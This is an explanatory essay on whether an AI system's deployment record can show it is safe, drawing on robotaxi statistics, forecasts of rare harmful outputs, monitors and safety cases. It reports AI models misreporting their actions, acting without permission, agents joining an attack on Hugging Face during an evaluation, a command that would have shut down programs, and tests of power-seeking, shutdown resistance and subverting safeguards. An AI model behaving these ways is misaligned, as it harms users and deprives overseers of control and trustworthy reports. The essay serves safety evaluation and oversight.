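Police reports and mileage surveys provide a human crash rate that regulators can compare with a robotaxi's. A coding agent's mistakes could in principle be compared with a programmer's in a similar way, since programmers also delete the wrong files. But there is no equivalent of police reports for programmers' mistakes, so their hourly rate is largely guesswork.

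Human performance is the wrong comparison for some harms. If a chatbot gives someone instructions for making a poison, its contribution should be judged by how much harder the person would have found it to get them elsewhere. Deployment records can't show this, because it depends on what would have happened without the chatbot.

The alternative is to set a limit on the risk itself. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough, meaning that they do not pose unacceptable risk. The developer or a regulator then has to say how much risk is acceptable. If the limit were one catastrophe per thousand years, the rule of three would require 3,000 years without one, so the argument would have to rest almost entirely on other evidence.

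### New versions, identical copies and new uses

Developers replace their models within months. GPT-6.1 Astra was due less than two months after GPT-6 Astra, and it did worse on OpenAI's tests of alignment, which measure how well a model does what people want. It misreported its actions and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The value of old driving miles depends on an update being no worse than the last version, which was not true of GPT-6.1 Astra.

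OpenAI caught the problem in testing before release, which counts in its favour. Requiring versions to pass such tests should reduce how often a released version is worse than its predecessor, but the tests can only stop a version that is worse in a way they measure.

A past safety record is even weaker evidence when the new system has new abilities. New driving software still only drives a car, but a new language model may be able to do things that no earlier model could. A model that cannot find weaknesses in other companies' computer systems will have a perfect record of not exploiting them, but that record is no evidence of whether a successor that can find them will exploit them. The strict proven-in-use rule allows past operation as evidence only if the system and conditions are identical, so few language models' records would remain valid for long.

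All copies of a model also share the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation that July. These do not count as 700 independent failures, and for the same reason, 1,200 agents that behaved well in one evaluation would not provide 1,200 independent pieces of evidence.

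Salako and Zhao say that engineers can reasonably assume independence when a system acts rarely and returns to the same state each time. Separate chatbot conversations partly fit this description if the chatbot keeps no memory of earlier ones. An agent in a long session does not fit it, because each step depends on the steps before it. A series of related inputs can then keep the agent in situations it handles badly, causing a run of failures. Agents that exchange messages can also pass mistakes to one another.

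The conditions of use change too. A robotaxi's makers can keep it off icy roads, but a general-purpose AI system has no fixed operating domain. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in an essay for the company that increasingly capable AIs operate in environments less and less like those they were trained in, and may fail to carry over the values they learnt in training. They also have to deal with a growing variety of other AIs. Some users will be hostile and keep changing their requests until one works.

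People also give more capable models harder work, so improving a model changes its mix of uses. Suppose a model causes harm once per million ordinary conversations and once per thousand long autonomous sessions. If long sessions make up 0.01% of its use, the overall rate is 1.1 harms per million uses. If their share rises to 1%, the rate rises to 11 per million, even though the model is no more dangerous in either kind of use.

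### What deployment evidence does well

Deployment is still a good way to find faults that tests written beforehand may miss. OpenAI gave a few of its own staff access to its long-running model and monitored it. The model behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, retrained the model and added a monitor that checks whole sessions instead of each action separately. OpenAI reports that improving the model's results on the new tests also led to safer behavior in use.

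Use at this scale also makes it possible to measure common harms very precisely. If one answer in a thousand contains a certain kind of error, a service with a billion interactions a day produces a million such errors. A full count would give the rate to within about 0.2%. Even a random sample of 100,000 answers would include about 100 errors, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%, as long as the reviewers recognised them.

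A large number of interactions also makes software changes less of a problem. Waymo would need about 69 weeks to drive 275 million miles with one software version. At a billion interactions a day, it takes about seven hours to show that a visible harm occurs less than once in 100 million interactions with a new model. The developer could leave the model unchanged for a week and still replace it several times a year. It could also give the model to a small share of users first, much as a robotaxi company can try new software on a few cars.

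Developers can also rerun past cases. Before restoring access to the long-running model, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran it again with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be of low severity. It warns that the model may not have repeated its earlier actions, because its behavior is partly random and the reconstructions were imperfect.

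The severity of a failure can depend on luck. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have shut down every program it had permission to stop, but the command timed out before it ran. Counting only failures that caused damage would have excluded this case, just as counting only crashes excludes a car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

OpenAI also reported in July that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since it began restoring access several weeks earlier. How much this shows depends on how often such events would otherwise have happened. The probability of four weeks without one would be only 2% if they happened once a week on average, but about 37% if they happened once a month.

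### Forecasting rare behavior

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, tried to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test. Their method relies on the randomness in a language model's answers. A model may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and answer it on the thousandth. They call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behavior its elicitation probability. Researchers can sometimes calculate it directly from the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word. They can also estimate it by asking the same query many times, whereas nobody can put a car through exactly the same encounter on a public road a thousand times.

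The greatest danger often comes from a few queries with unusually high probabilities. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that only one query in $n$ reaches, which serves as a forecast for the worst of $n$ queries. Jones and colleagues used extreme value theory, the same branch of statistics that analysts use to predict crashes from near misses, and found that the highest probabilities roughly follow

$$-\ln Q(n) = Cn^{-k}$$

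They estimate $C$ and $k$ from the ten most dangerous queries in the test, and then use the formula for larger values of $n$.

Suppose, for example, that the worst of 100 queries has a one in a million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. Then $-\ln Q$ falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. The formula is based on the assumption that it keeps falling by a third with every tenfold increase in the number of queries.

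| Queries | Chance of a harmful answer from the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.7% (forecast) |
| 1 million | 6.5% (forecast) |

A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would almost certainly have found nothing. But the forecast is sensitive to the measurements. If the worst of the 1,000 queries had a chance of one in 30,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for a million queries would fall from 6.5% to 1.4%.

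To check the method, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. Using four Claude models, they forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries from the results for 100 to 1,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000.

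The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the misses must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. That is a serious weakness for anyone relying on a single forecast. However, forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high, and only 34% were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries' scores.

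Most of these tests measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, but a model can give the same instructions in many different words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers collected whole answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

Jones and colleagues also tested whether different instructions about a model's role, such as acting as a health assistant, would lead it to seek power, resist being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. The model answered multiple-choice questions, and forecasts of its highest chance of choosing the bad option across instructions were off by 5 percentage points on average. Where no instruction in the test had pushed that chance above 50%, the average error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the simpler method.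 Developers most need forecasts in these cases, but the improvement was modest. Jones and colleagues also caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended use.

Risk can add up even if no single query is very dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. One study found that this combined risk could be high in its data even when every individual probability was low.

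The forecasts extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in use would require six. The researchers think the method would extend to such volumes, but checking this would require millions or billions of queries. They also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, so the results don't show whether the forecasts hold when users change their behavior. The method can measure an unwanted behavior only after someone has specified it, so it could not have warned OpenAI about failures nobody had thought to test for.

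Jones and colleagues suggest also using the method after release. A developer could track the highest elicitation probability among real queries and update the forecast as use changes, so the forecast would depend less on old test data.

### Operating experience in safety cases

Some developers now use safety cases to combine such evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument can combine a record of use with tests and evidence about how the developer built the system, just as Bayesian methods combine road miles with earlier evidence about a car.

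*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 29 September 2026, sets out guidelines for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. The guidelines cover the model's alignment, the barriers that contain it and the monitoring of its actions. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they do not cover internal or external deployment, so they are not an argument that a released model is safe.

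As the newspaper describes them, the guidelines use operating records mainly to catch and investigate failures. Monitors should detect nearly all misaligned actions and be able to pause a training run before it leads to harm. Developers should store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, and track whether models recognise that they are being tested. These measures address the observation problem, because a clean record would be very weak evidence of safety if an agent could edit its own log or behaved well only during tests.

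OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity. In other words, the company does not expect one model's safety case to transfer easily to the next.

By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by its own staff, and again before it reached the public. This resembles the staged expansion that Bishop and colleagues analysed for cars, but the conditions also change between stages. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes, sealed-off computer environments with no live internet access. A harm-free record from that stage is partly evidence about the sandbox, just as a supervised car's record is partly evidence about the person at the wheel. Recording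 the attempted actions that the sandbox blocked would help, as examining takeovers does for cars.

Operating experience has a more direct role in work by Apollo Research, one of four outside organisations that agreed in November to assess OpenAI's models and safeguards. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the four claims that Apollo will examine:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' safeguards.
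- Demanding tests do not lead them to try.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

The claim about internal use is an argument from operating experience, and its value depends on the claim about detection. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure, from the training and test evidence, that a model will not attempt subversion. If OpenAI's monitors would have an 80% chance of exposing a model that did, a clean record raises the assessor's confidence to 98%. If that chance were only 20%, the same record would raise the assessor's confidence to 92%. Longer use would help only if it gave the monitors new chances to detect an attempt, and it would not help with attempts they cannot recognise.

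Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it cannot request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments but argues that they fall short of a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The assessments will still let outsiders examine some of the records behind a claim about operating experience, whereas people who rely on Waymo's mileage figures cannot examine the records behind them.

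### What a deployment-based claim should state

A developer who argues that an AI system is safe because of its record should state:

- which harm it counted, and whether the unit of exposure is a query, a task or an hour of autonomous work;
- how many of those uses gave the harm a real chance to occur;
- what share of them people or monitors examined, and how many known failures the same checks caught;
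- which human rate or limit on acceptable risk it used for comparison, and why;
- which version of the model and its safeguards produced the record, and why any later version should be no worse;
- how many independent occasions there were for a failure that would affect many copies together;
- which users, tools and permissions the record covers, and which changes would end the claim.

Suppose a developer runs one version of a coding agent for 40 million sessions, each under an hour and without internet access. A monitor checks every session and finds no case in which the agent deleted a user's files without permission. In a separate test, the monitor catches 45 of 50 planted deletions, or 90%. The developer can then claim with 95% confidence that such deletions happen in fewer than about one in 12 million sessions, if the sessions are independent and the monitor catches real deletions as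 often as planted ones. With only 50 planted deletions, the monitor's true detection rate could be as low as 78%, which would weaken the bound to about one in 10 million. If the developer replaced the model or gave the agent internet access, it would need new evidence before repeating the claim.
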